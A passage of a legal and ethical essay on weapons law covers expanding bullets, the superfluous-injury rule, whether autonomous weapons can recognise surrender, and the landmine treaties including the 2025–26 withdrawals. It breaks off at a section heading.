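In the 1890s British troops on the north-west frontier of India complained that their new small-bore rifle did not stop a charging man. Its bullet had a hard metal jacket and tended to pass straight through him. Edward Crossman, writing in *Scientific American* in 1915, said that hitting the hill fighters with it "seemed merely to exasperate them". The British responded with a bullet that left some of its lead core exposed, so that it flattened in the body and tore a wider wound. It became known as the dumdum, after the arsenal near Calcutta where the army first made it.

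Finabel (2026), a centre for cooperation between European armies, points out that bullets before the mid-nineteenth century were usually made of soft lead and also expanded on impact. The Dum-Dum therefore partly brought back an older kind of wound, which makes it harder to choose a baseline for calling its wounds excessive.

The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the issue of expanding bullets at the Hague conference of 1899. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, shows how poor the evidence against the British Dum-Dum was. Much of it came from Paul von Bruns, a German professor who had fired bullets into animal carcasses, but he had used German-made soft-nosed Mauser bullets, not the Dum-Dum. William Crozier, an American delegate, complained that the conference was condemning the Dum-Dum without proof. The British surgeon Alexander Ogston argued that a bullet's weight and speed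 caused most of the damage. Several other armies used heavier or faster bullets, which their governments were not proposing to ban.

Sir John Ardagh, the British delegate, accepted the principle of 1868. He said the English public would never sanction a projectile that caused useless suffering. But he argued that the extra injury was useful, because a jacketed bullet did not stop a determined attacker before he reached the soldier who had fired it. If that was true, the St Petersburg argument did not count against the Dum-Dum, because disabling the enemy was the permitted aim and the ordinary bullet was failing to do it. Two British writers, Hamilton and Barker, added that the Dum-Dum was more merciful because it stopped in one man, whereas a jacketed bullet might go through two or three and badly injure a fourth.

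Ardagh damaged his case by tying it to "savage races" who supposedly fought on when a European would have fallen. Some of the ban's supporters thought the same way. Friedrich von Esmarch, the surgeon who appealed to the conference for a ban, considered the bullets perhaps excusable against "fanatical barbarians". Hamilton and Barker saw that this was inconsistent, since a bullet allowable against black men could not be wrong against white men.

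Every delegation except the British and American voted for the ban. The others gave up little, since few armies besides Britain's used such bullets. The *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily* (1899) gives as examples bullets whose hard envelope leaves part of the core bare or "is pierced with incisions". It bound the parties only in wars among themselves, and Britain joined in 1907. *Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)*, part of the ICRC's study of customary law (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005), finds that the ban now applies in civil as well as international wars. The United States disagrees, and its law of war manual, which cites Crozier's objection, treats expanding bullets as unlawful only if they are "calculated to cause superfluous injury".

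### Weighing injury against military need

The 1899 conference also adopted a general rule, Article 23(e) of the Hague Regulations, which forbids weapons "propres à causer des maux superflus" (of a nature to cause superfluous harm). The unratified draft of 1874 had contained a similar clause. The French text is the authentic one, and McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, explains that the English version of 1907 rendered the phrase as "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering". "Calculated" suggests that the designer's intention matters. Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I went back to "of a nature to cause", but the American manual keeps "calculated".

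In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice defined unnecessary suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". Applying this definition requires knowing both how badly a weapon injures people and what its user gains by injuring them that way. Anti-tank weapons, for example, kill a high proportion of the crews they hit, but they have to be powerful enough to stop a tank.

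States disagree about how to make the comparison. Lawand and colleagues report general agreement that suffering with no military purpose breaks the rule. Many states also forbid suffering that is out of proportion to the military advantage, and some also consider whether another weapon would have achieved the same result. Suppose a new bullet stops an attacker one second sooner than the standard round but doubles his risk of dying. If only purposeless suffering is unlawful, the army may use the bullet, because stopping him sooner has a military purpose. If proportion matters, someone has to judge whether stopping him one second sooner justifies doubling his risk of death. If alternatives matter, the answer depends on whether a less deadly bullet would stop him as quickly.

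### The SIrUS project

In the 1990s the ICRC tried to put the injury side of the comparison on a medical footing. Its SIrUS project, named after "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", brought together experts in weapons, medicine, law and communications under the surgeon Robin Coupland. They started from the ICRC's records of 26,636 war-wounded people admitted to hospital and added figures from military publications. In Coupland (1998), *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"*, the group proposed that a weapon fails if its design foreseeably causes any of the following:

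- a specific disease, abnormal physiological or psychological state, permanent disability or disfigurement
- death in more than 25 per cent of cases in the field, or more than 5 per cent in hospital
- grade 3 wounds, the largest on the Red Cross's scale
- effects for which there is no well-recognised and proven treatment.

The thresholds came from the injuries that ordinary weapons cause. Grade 3 wounds occurred in 9.9 per cent of the 5,138 patients with bullet wounds and 8.3 per cent of the 3,157 injured by fragments. Among patients who reached hospital within a day, 4.6 per cent of those with bullet wounds died, as did 4.0 per cent of those hit by fragments and 18.6 per cent of those with burns, though there were only 102 burn patients.

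Every weapon that states had already banned met at least one of the criteria. Exploding bullets met those for deaths and wound size, and Dum-Dum bullets met the one for wound size. Coupland thought these criteria were a better approach than the 1899 ban, which depends on how a bullet is made. A faster bullet with a complete jacket may open the same large wound and still be legal.

The method was biased because its baseline was the weapons armies already used. Rifles and shells passed because the group had set the limits just above their levels. The figures could therefore show that a weapon was unusual, but not that its injuries were unnecessary. Coupland recognised part of the problem when he accepted that the mortality limit could not decide the case of anti-tank weapons, because armies needed them.

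Governments thought that military need should be considered in every case. When their experts met in Switzerland in January 2001, some questioned the data behind the wound scale, but the legal objection about military need was more serious. McClelland, a British officer who reviewed his army's new weapons, wrote that the project supplied "only half the equation", since nobody can call an injury superfluous without knowing what was militarily necessary. The experts did not broadly accept the proposals, and the ICRC dropped the thresholds. Under its 2006 guide, reviewers should still consider wound size, mortality and treatment, but they weigh these factors against the weapon's military purpose instead of applying numerical limits.

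The governments were right about the law. But their objection left the rule without an agreed measure of either injury or need.

### Why police may use expanding bullets

Many police forces carry expanding bullets that soldiers may not fire at an enemy. In *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities*, Longuet (2016) defends this difference, arguing that the bullets' effects vary with their type and the circumstances, and that their use raises different issues in police work than in combat.

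Expanding bullets are more useful to police than to soldiers. A police officer typically fires a pistol at close range with bystanders nearby, and a pistol bullet carries much less energy than a rifle bullet. An expanding bullet is less likely to go through the suspect or ricochet. It also stops him faster, which matters because police should shoot only to end an immediate threat to life. A soldier is allowed to shoot an enemy who is 300 metres away and poses no immediate threat, so stopping him half a second sooner gains little.

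So the same kind of bullet can be cruel in one setting and sensible in another, which would be strange if making a wide wound were wrong in itself. The settings also overlap, since a soldier facing a suicide bomber in a crowded market has the same reasons as a police officer to want an expanding bullet. The ban makes no exception for that soldier, though some American military lawyers have argued for allowing expanding bullets in such cases.

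### The same wound from a soldier and a turret

Suppose a saboteur carrying explosives approaches the depot fence at night. The sentry fires one jacketed rifle round from 150 metres, which breaks the man's thigh bone, and he falls. Now suppose an autonomous turret had been on duty instead, with the same model of rifle and the same ammunition. It selects the man and fires, and the bullet enters at the same point and speed, causing an injury that a surgeon could not distinguish from the first.

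Under the Court's definition, the sentry and the turret cause the same harm for the same military objective, which is to keep explosives away from the ammunition. So if the injury was unavoidable when the sentry fired, it was also unavoidable when the turret did. Either shot would have been unlawful with a Dum-Dum bullet.

Coupland explains why the rule works this way by separating the effects of a weapon's design from the effects of its use. Design mostly determines the kind of wound, while use determines who is wounded and how many people are wounded. Replacing the sentry with a turret need not change what the bullet does to a person. It changes how the army comes to shoot that particular person, and other rules govern the choice of target.

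This comparison assumes that the two aim alike. Soldiers usually aim at the torso because it is the easiest part to hit, but a sufficiently accurate turret might hit the head every time. Coupland treats a sniper's decision to aim at heads as a question of how the weapon is used. The turret's programmers would have set its aim point in advance, so it would arguably be part of the design. Nearly everyone the turret hit would die, and a reviewer could reasonably invoke the 1868 objection to weapons that make death inevitable. But the army could meet that objection by changing the aim point and leaving the turret autonomous. A computerised sight that steered a human sentry's shots to the head would raise the same problem.

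The turret may also need less force than the sentry. Ardagh wanted the Dum-Dum because a soldier might die if his attacker kept coming. A turret has no life to lose, so its owner might be able to let it stop attackers more slowly, provided the depot stayed safe. An injury that was unavoidable for the sentry could then be avoidable for the turret, and a strict reading of the rule might require milder ammunition. This legal difference is a reason to change the turret's cartridge, and with a milder one the turret would satisfy the rule more easily than the sentry does.

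### Whether dread counts as suffering

A critic could reply that suffering includes more than the wound. Shepard's diary from 1915 is evidence that soldiers care how they die, and being hunted by a machine might be worse than facing a rifleman. The law gives this argument some support. The French word *maux* is broad enough to cover more than bodily injury, and the ICRC's 2006 guide lists lasting psychological changes in victims among the factors reviewers may consider. Coupland also thought that people find a weapon more abhorrent if soldiers cannot take cover from it.

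To condemn the turret on this ground, lawyers would have to accept that fear can make a weapon unlawful even if its wounds are ordinary. The SIrUS psychological criterion covered only weapons designed to cause effects such as disorientation or psychosis, and Coupland set aside the fear and stress that all weapons produce as "neither specific nor abnormal". Critics would need evidence that the machine's autonomy causes a psychological harm distinct from that of being shot at.

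Such a harm would be hard to attribute to the nature of the weapon. The saboteur at the dark fence doesn't know whether a sentry or a turret is watching him, so he would dread the turret only because he believed it was there. The army could produce the same dread by posting a human sentry and spreading a rumour of a turret, or avoid it by keeping a real turret secret. The dread might also fade as soldiers grew used to such weapons, so even if the law accepted the objection, its force would depend on how soldiers felt at the time.

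Lawyers would also have to decide that the fear was excessive for its military purpose. Frightened soldiers take cover, retreat or surrender, which weakens the enemy without killing anyone. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks meant mainly to terrorise civilians but has no matching rule for soldiers. If a weapon could be banned just for causing fear, heavy artillery would be an obvious candidate, because so many soldiers broke down under shelling in the First World War.

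The manner of death is an even worse fit. If the turret's bullet kills the saboteur before he hears the shot, he never learns that a machine chose him, so that fact cannot have added to his suffering. Anyone who still thinks that being chosen by a machine wronged him must mean a wrong he did not have to feel, such as an affront to his dignity. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line. An objection to targeting itself would apply even if the shot missed.

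## Denial of quarter, perfidy and the recognition of surrender

Article 23 of the Hague Regulations prohibits armies from killing or wounding enemies treacherously, killing or wounding an enemy who has laid down his arms and surrendered, and declaring that they will give no quarter. These rules ban methods of fighting, whatever kind of wound results, and the wrong lies in a decision or a policy. An officer who announces that his men will take no prisoners breaks the law even if they ignore him and nobody dies.

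If sending a machine instead of a soldier amounted to one of these methods, it would be unlawful whatever ammunition the machine fired. Denial of quarter is the most likely candidate, because a weapon that cannot recognise surrender seems to leave its targets no way to give up.

### The modern rules and their reasons

Additional Protocol I restates the three prohibitions in more detail. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means "inviting the confidence of an adversary" that the law protects him or requires him to protect someone else, with intent to betray that confidence. The standard example is a soldier who waves a white flag and then shoots the men who come to capture him. Camouflage, decoys and false radio messages are lawful because they don't exploit the enemy's respect for the law.

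Article 40 forbids an army to order that there be no survivors, to threaten the enemy with this, or to fight on that basis. Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. A person is *hors de combat* if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because he is unconscious, wounded or sick. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

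These rules are justified partly by their results, because they make surrender possible. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the first detailed study of the ethics of surrender to autonomous weapons, Robert Sparrow argues that surrender saves the lives of the people who give up and of the soldiers who would have died fighting them. Surrender works only if each side trusts the other's signals, and perfidy destroys that trust.

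The other reason is that surrender removes the justification for killing the person who surrenders. A soldier may kill an enemy who is asleep or eating lunch because that enemy will fight again. This no longer applies once he has surrendered, even if he is the last survivor of a garrison and nobody would ever find out he was killed.

Lieber's code of 1863 allowed two exceptions to the duty to give quarter. Under the code, a commander "in great straits" could refuse it if taking prisoners would endanger his own force, and troops known to give no quarter were to receive none. The modern rules dropped both exceptions. Under Article 41(3) of Additional Protocol I, a patrol that captures soldiers in unusual combat conditions and cannot evacuate them must release them, even though they may rejoin their army. Killing a person who has surrendered is therefore closer to a *malum in se*, an act wrong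 in itself, than anything the law on bullets prohibits. But a machine that holds its fire when people surrender does not commit this wrong.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow grants that machines may learn to tell military targets from civilian ones, but he thinks recognising surrender is harder. A weapon might identify an enemy soldier from his body heat and the radar reflection of his rifle, but to recognise that he is surrendering it has to work out what he is doing, perhaps through smoke. The signs of surrender also vary. A tank crew typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and climbs out, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag.

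Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender fundamentally means recognising an intention. An autonomous weapon would also have to detect pretence, or troops could put up their hands whenever it appeared and resume fighting when it left. Human Rights Watch goes further in *Making the Case* (2016), saying that identifying a surrendering soldier depends on subtle clues such as tone of voice and facial expression.

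Sparrow describes three standards for how reliably a machine must recognize surrender. The first is what soldiers actually achieve, including careless ones. The second is what a soldier achieves by making every reasonable effort. The third is near perfection, on the ground that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked at all. The equal-performance test uses the second standard.

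Sparrow looks for ways around the problem. Requiring a person to approve every attack would solve it, but the weapon would no longer be autonomous. Soldiers could carry radio beacons that signal surrender, but insurgents probably wouldn't have them, and a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender. Sparrow thinks the best option is to confine the weapons to settings where surrender is rare or easy to detect, such as attacks on submerged submarines.

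Where none of this works, Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". A torpedo may run for forty minutes, and the target ship might surrender in that time. Sparrow considers hitting it then a tragedy but not a war crime, because the person who fired could check for signs of surrender beforehand. But someone who launches an unmanned submarine to hunt every warship in a wide area has little idea which ships will have surrendered by the time it finds them.

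Sparrow raises two objections to the long leash: that no human has checked whether the particular target has surrendered, and that whoever launched the weapon has arguably denied quarter. He does not fully endorse either. He thinks a low enough risk might be acceptable, but still feels it would be wrong to launch a weapon that might strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

### What the attacker should have recognised

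Heller replies that the law of surrender depends on behaviour rather than intentions. A soldier who privately wants to stop fighting but gives no sign remains a lawful target. One who raises his hands is protected, even if his enemies suspect a trick, until he does something hostile such as reaching for his rifle. Heller thinks machines can learn to recognise these movements. He adds that people must be bad at detecting perfidy too, because otherwise it would have died out, and that a machine with no instinct for self-preservation could wait longer before firing.

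This is a good answer to the claim that a weapon must read minds. Heller is less convincing when he says that surrender involves a limited number of recognised behaviours. The ICRC commentary he relies on introduces its examples, such as raised hands and a white flag, with the words "in general", and a frightened person may signal surrender in some other way.

Wounded soldiers are a harder case because they may give no signal. A heat sensor cannot show whether a man lying still in a ditch is asleep, hiding or unconscious. The attacker may lawfully shoot him if he is asleep or hiding, but not if he is unconscious. A rifleman 300 metres away would often be unable to tell the difference either.

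Article 41 takes account of what an attacker can perceive, because it protects a person who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. An artillery crew twenty kilometres away cannot see a man raise his hands, and if nobody has told them that the enemy is surrendering, they do not break the rule by firing. The law also does not generally require attackers to offer a chance to surrender first. Article 42 makes an exception for an airman who has parachuted from a stricken aircraft into enemy-held territory. Once he lands, he must have an opportunity to surrender before he is attacked, unless he is plainly committing a hostile act. A drone that attacked every armed person near a crash site would break that rule.

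A weapon's inability to recognise surrender does not by itself amount to a refusal of quarter. If it did, howitzers would be unlawful. But the comparison with artillery is less helpful when the machine is close to its target. Suppose a deserter walks towards the depot gun under a floodlight with his arms up. A sentry in the same place would have to hold fire, but the gun cannot recognise raised hands, and the officer who switched it on is asleep.

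If "the circumstances" are those of the sleeping officer, an army can reduce its duties by replacing a sentry who can see with a gun that can't. If they are those where the shot is fired, the gun has to do about as well as a sentry would. The wording allows either reading, but the second fits the rule's purpose better. The original depot gun is lawful under both, because it performed as well as the sentry.

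Aircraft raise a different difficulty because a pilot can see people surrendering but cannot take them prisoner. In February 2007, the crew of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq reported that two men wanted to surrender. According to military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, a lawyer advised that the men could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them.

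Some writers on military ethics hold that surrender requires a unit that can take control of the people surrendering. Sparrow rejects this as an excuse for machines, and Article 41 supports him. The article protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" and lists being in the enemy's power as a separate ground for protection. The lawyer's advice was therefore wrong, or at least far too broad, and the killing was worse because the crew could see the men.

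### Surrendering to a machine

People were signalling surrender to drones as early as 1991, when Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloths at a Pioneer, a small unarmed aircraft that the American battleship *Wisconsin* used to direct its guns. The soldiers had learned that shells tended to follow it. The men watching its video understood the signal, so in effect the Iraqis surrendered to the ship's crew.

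Surrender to drones has become an organised practice in Ukraine. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut used gestures to plead with a drone, and its operators dropped him a note telling him to follow it. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no infantry present.

Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project, which encourages Russians to surrender, has since released an animated film that explains step by step how to surrender to a drone, according to Noviny.sk's *Keď sa objaví dron, nemusí útočiť* (2026). Channel 24's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026) reports that three Russians near Pokrovsk followed a drone with a loudspeaker to Ukrainian positions in July 2026. *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026), from the Russian state news agency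 RIA Novosti, reports that a Russian drone likewise guided a Ukrainian soldier to Russian lines.

Both armies have reason to publicise successful surrenders, but not cases where their drones killed people who were trying to surrender. The reports therefore show that surrendering to a remote machine is possible, but not how often it works.

*Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) describes a campaign in which Ukrainian forces dropped remotely controlled, armed ground robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines. A video shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding the prisoners, but CNN could not verify the video or the Ukrainian account. Hunger may have mattered as much as the robots, since some prisoners described eating bark and grass.

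These were surrenders to people using machines, but they still answer the argument that nobody can surrender to something that cannot take prisoners. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, a guide from a Geneva centre on security governance, divides surrender into an attempt, its processing and its completion. A drone can recognise the attempt and lead the person to soldiers who complete the surrender.

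### What better recognition would cure

Sparrow wrote in 2015 that reliable recognition of surrender might be decades away in many settings. Computer vision has improved a lot since then, and ordinary software can now read a handwritten sign or track the position of a person's arms. This is harder on a small attack drone's cheap processor, through smoke, in the last second of its dive. Better sensors and software would help, and an army could require the drone to turn away if its camera failed.

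Even if a weapon could recognize every surrender, it would also have to be able to break off its attack, and a drone would need somewhere to lead its prisoners. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a Ukrainian assault that Russian drones defeated. If the robots had reached the trenches, the Ukrainians would have needed a plan for Russians who surrendered, such as a route to Ukrainian lines. Without one, the Russians could have pretended to surrender until the robots moved on.

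The better view is that pretending to surrender to an autonomous gun would be perfidy. This is not obvious, because a gun has no confidence to betray, but on this view the adversary is the army behind the gun, which has set it to respect surrender and loses soldiers if the enemy exploits this. If soldiers could freely deceive machines, armies would have a reason to make machines ignore raised hands. Conversely, an army that used a loudspeaker drone to promise people safety and then killed those who followed it would commit perfidy whether a pilot or a computer flew the drone.

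Armies can deal with these problems through planning, communications and rules, but those measures would not answer Sparrow's complaint that no human checked this particular target. He suggests that the duty to take precautions may be owed to the person whose life is at stake, in which case a low average risk would not be enough. At the depot, though, the gun does check whether the man at the fence has raised his hands, as reliably as the sentry did. The man's only remaining complaint could be that a person should have made the check. The rules on surrender protect him from attack, but they do not require that a person, rather than a machine, recognize his surrender.

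### An order to attack everyone in an area

In 2024 Ukrainian forces tested ten autonomous drones near Bakhmut. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose company made the drones, said his side only had to launch them to know that "everything will be dead" within the area it had chosen (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, 2026). The drones flew to the front and switched to a "Terminator" mode designed to find and attack any target in a set area, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers.

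Expecting nobody to survive an attack is different from deciding to kill any survivors. Kokhanovskyy's remark sounds like a declaration of no quarter, but an artillery officer might say the same of a heavy barrage. The published accounts do not establish whether anyone tried to surrender or whether the drones could have recognised an attempt.

A clearer case is an officer who releases a hundred drones over a valley for three days with instructions to attack every human-shaped source of heat. The drones cannot recognise surrender, and he cannot recall them. By the second day the survivors want to give up but have no way to do so. If he had ordered infantry to kill everyone they found in the valley for three days, no matter what those people did, he would plainly have denied quarter.

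The officer might reply that he never wanted to kill surrendering soldiers and would have preferred more capable drones. Sparrow recognises that whether this defence succeeds depends on what the rule requires. The officer may not have broken it if it forbids only the deliberate denial of every chance to surrender, but he has if it requires him to safeguard that chance.

Article 40 seems to prohibit what he did even on a fairly narrow reading, because it forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there shall be no survivors, as well as ordering that there be none. He knew that people in the valley would remain targets after they surrendered, and he arranged the attack so that nobody could stop it. His regret about the drones' limits doesn't change the basis on which he fought. A criminal court might find the case harder, because the International Criminal Court's definition of the offence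 requires a declaration or order to subordinate forces, and drones may not count as such forces.

In this case the officer commits the wrong. He could avoid it by using drones that recognise surrender, which could still select and attack targets by themselves, or by watching the valley and keeping a working recall signal. He could also commit the same wrong without autonomous weapons, by shelling the valley for three days and ordering his radio operators to ignore offers of surrender.

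### Mercy

Soldiers sometimes spare enemies whom they may lawfully kill. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such stories about the "naked soldier". One comes from the poet Robert Graves, who saw a German bathing behind the lines in the First World War. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German.

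Heller retells another story, from Anzio in 1944. British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather, apparently unaware that he was exposed, and frightened him away instead of shooting. Their sergeant told them they should have killed him, because he would now reveal where their trenches were.

No rule required either act of mercy, but some philosophers think war should leave room for it. Alex Leveringhaus wants to preserve a human's freedom not to pull the trigger. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, thought the most offensive part of being killed by a machine was losing the hope of mercy.

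If the argument is about how many people survive, it depends on the facts. Heller cites figures from Vietnam suggesting that about 90 per cent of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat, and some of the rest may have held back out of fear rather than pity. Human feeling can also lead soldiers to kill. Shepard's regiment resolved to take no prisoners after the gas attack of 1915, whereas a machine would have had no desire for revenge. An army could also programme a gun to spare anyone who was unarmed and undressed, and such a gun would have spared the bather whom Graves's sergeant shot.

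Heyns's version doesn't depend on numbers. He would presumably say that the programmed gun shows no mercy, because it feels no pity and could not have chosen otherwise. That seems right, but a duty to preserve the possibility of pity would also rule out much fighting that the laws of war permit. A gunner firing at map coordinates never sees the people he might have spared, and he cannot call the shell back once he has fired it.

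## Mines and other weapons that fire without a human choosing the target

A soldier who buries a landmine knows even less about his victims than a gunner who fires at map coordinates. He knows where the mine is, but not who will step on it or when. The American law of war manual describes mines as "rudimentary autonomous weapons" for this reason, and Wallach, in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, calls anti-personnel mines the "dumbest, most indiscriminate, and autonomous weapons of all". Governments have negotiated over mines for more than a century, so if they have ever objected to killing people without a human choosing the target, that objection is most likely to appear in the mine treaties.

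### The 1907 convention on sea mines

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship's hull strikes them. Some broke loose and drifted. An American letter of 1906, held by the State Department's Office of the Historian, warned that drifting mines had endangered all shipping in the Yellow Sea during the war and since. China, which had been neutral, told the Hague conference of 1907 that mines had killed hundreds of its fishermen and sailors, according to *The Peace Conference* (1907), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*. Britain proposed abolishing floating mines and restricting anchored ones.

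The conference that adopted Hague Convention VIII (1907) restricted contact mines instead of banning them. The preamble says they were "impossible to forbid" and gives the safety of peaceful shipping as a reason to restrict them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed. An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. Navies may not mine an enemy's coast solely to stop merchant ships, and if they stop watching a minefield, they must warn shipowners as soon as military needs permit.

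Of the rules in these early treaties, the one-hour rule comes closest to requiring human control. But the same convention allows a navy to leave an anchored mine armed against warships for months with nobody in control of it, as long as the mine stays where it was put. The delegates cared about control because a drifting mine might hit a fishing boat, and they don't seem to have objected to a mine sinking a warship that no officer had chosen.

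The convention applied only if every country in the war had joined it, and a legal history titled *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since. The convention also does not cover modern mines that react to a ship's sound or magnetic field. It has nevertheless influenced customary law.

### From restricting landmines to banning them

Casey-Maslen (2010), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, a short history for the United Nations, traces the treaty rules on landmines to meetings that the ICRC held in the 1970s. States could not agree on landmines in time for Additional Protocol I, so they dealt with them in a 1980 protocol to the CCW. The protocol allowed armies to keep using landmines but banned directing them at civilians or laying them indiscriminately.

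States tightened the protocol in 1996. Anti-personnel mines now had to contain enough metal for a detector to find them. Outside fenced and guarded areas, at least 90 per cent also had to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand could still work after 120 days. These rules limit how long a mine may threaten civilians, but they still permit a weapon that, while live, will kill whoever steps on it.

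Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that campaigners wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines but could not get one through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons because its members decide by consensus. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997.

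### A mine that its victim sets off

The Ottawa Convention (1997) obliges its parties "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, or to make, keep or transfer them. It defines them as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Whether the convention bans a charge therefore depends on what makes it explode. A Claymore is a curved box that sprays about 700 steel balls in one direction. A soldier who watches a path and fires a Claymore with a hand switch does not break the convention. If he uses a tripwire instead, he has laid a banned mine, although the steel balls would cause the same wounds.

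The convention only partly matches the rule that critics of autonomous weapons want. It allows the charge when a person chooses the victim and bans it when nobody does, but it does not cover mines designed for vehicles, even though a lorry driver also sets off the mine himself and may well die in the explosion. Anti-vehicle mines are excluded even if they carry a device that explodes when someone tampers with them.

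The convention's line has little to do with autonomy, as the depot from the earlier sections shows. If the army wired Claymores to the camera and software that aimed the depot gun, a person's presence would explode them, so a party to the convention probably could not use them. It could keep the gun, because a gun that fires bullets is not a munition that explodes when someone approaches. Both devices would select the same people with the same accuracy and without human intervention, so a rule against machines choosing their victims would treat them alike.

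According to the preamble, the ban is needed because anti-personnel mines harm hundreds of people a week, "mostly innocent and defenceless civilians and especially children". They also hold back economic development, keep refugees from going home, and have other severe consequences "for years after emplacement". Campaigners made the same arguments. The ICRC spoke of "landmine carnage", and the Norwegian Nobel Committee, which gave the campaigners the 1997 Peace Prize, noted that more than a hundred million mines were probably scattered across several continents.

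The preamble also mentions public conscience and the rule against superfluous injury. But the public was responding to maimed civilians, and superfluous injury cannot explain why the tripwire matters, because a Claymore causes the same injuries with or without one. Civilian harm does explain it, because a tripwire cannot tell a child from a soldier and may still be there after the army has gone home. A soldier with a switch can look before he fires, and once he leaves, a passerby is unlikely to set off the Claymore. On this reasoning, having a human fire the weapon matters because it protects civilians.

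The ban covers mines that destroy themselves within hours, though the United States, which never joined the convention, has long defended them as much safer. Their inclusion does not necessarily show that states objected to something besides lasting harm, because campaigners wanted a rule without exceptions, self-destruct mechanisms sometimes fail, and a short-lived mine is no better than any other at telling soldiers from civilians while it is active. The convention would also prohibit an imaginary mine that recognised enemy soldiers, spared anyone who surrendered and reliably deactivated at the end of the war, even though it would cause none of the harms listed in the preamble. In this respect the ban resembles the drink-driving law, which also applies in cases where the harm it aims to prevent is absent.

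Mines and other explosive remnants of war still killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to the campaign's annual survey, cited by Global Rift. At least 84 per cent were civilians.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became the first states to give notice that they were leaving the convention. Tomiko Ichikawa, the Japanese diplomat presiding over its members' meetings, noted this with regret in her *Statement by the 22MSP President* (2025). The three withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

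The convention requires a departing state to give its reasons. Estonia's notice, which the United Nations circulated in 2025, cited a deteriorated security situation. Latvia's notice, also in the United Nations treaty records, stated that the country had kept its obligations since joining in 2005 but had reconsidered its position. Lithuania's defence minister said the country was leaving because it needed to strengthen deterrence and defence, according to Xinhua's *Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania officially withdraw from mine ban treaty* (2025). The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* (From dispensable to necessary?) finds that all five departing states justified leaving by the worsened security situation. It attributes Finland's decision mainly to new assessments of Russian tactics in Ukraine.

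The five differed in how urgently they wanted mines. Estonia announced in March 2025 that it was withdrawing from the treaty out of regional solidarity and had no current plans to develop, stockpile or use mines (Overt Defense, 2025). Finland, by contrast, plans to produce a million, according to Newdick's *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026).

These reasons fit poorly with the view that mines are wrong in themselves. A dangerous neighbour makes mines more useful, but it would not justify an act that is wrong in itself, such as killing prisoners. The withdrawals suggest that these five governments had weighed the military value of mines against the harm to civilians, and reached a different conclusion once they expected mines to be more useful.

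A government might do something it considers evil because it fears for its survival. The five states were at peace, so they were not acting in desperation, but the convention gave them a reason to act early. Under Article 20, a state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends, so a government that wanted mines available in an emergency had to leave beforehand. Ukraine, which is at war, instead announced that it had "suspended" the convention. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts reject this, saying the treaty does not allow it.

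The right to withdraw proves little, because even the Chemical Weapons Convention has a withdrawal clause. The Ottawa Convention still has 162 member states, including Norway, which also borders Russia, and some of them may think mines are evil. But the critics of the withdrawals objected to the harm mines cause, rather than to the lack of a human decision to kill. The British mine-clearance charity MAG objected that this harm is indiscriminate, and Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, warned of civilian casualties.

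### The argument from intent

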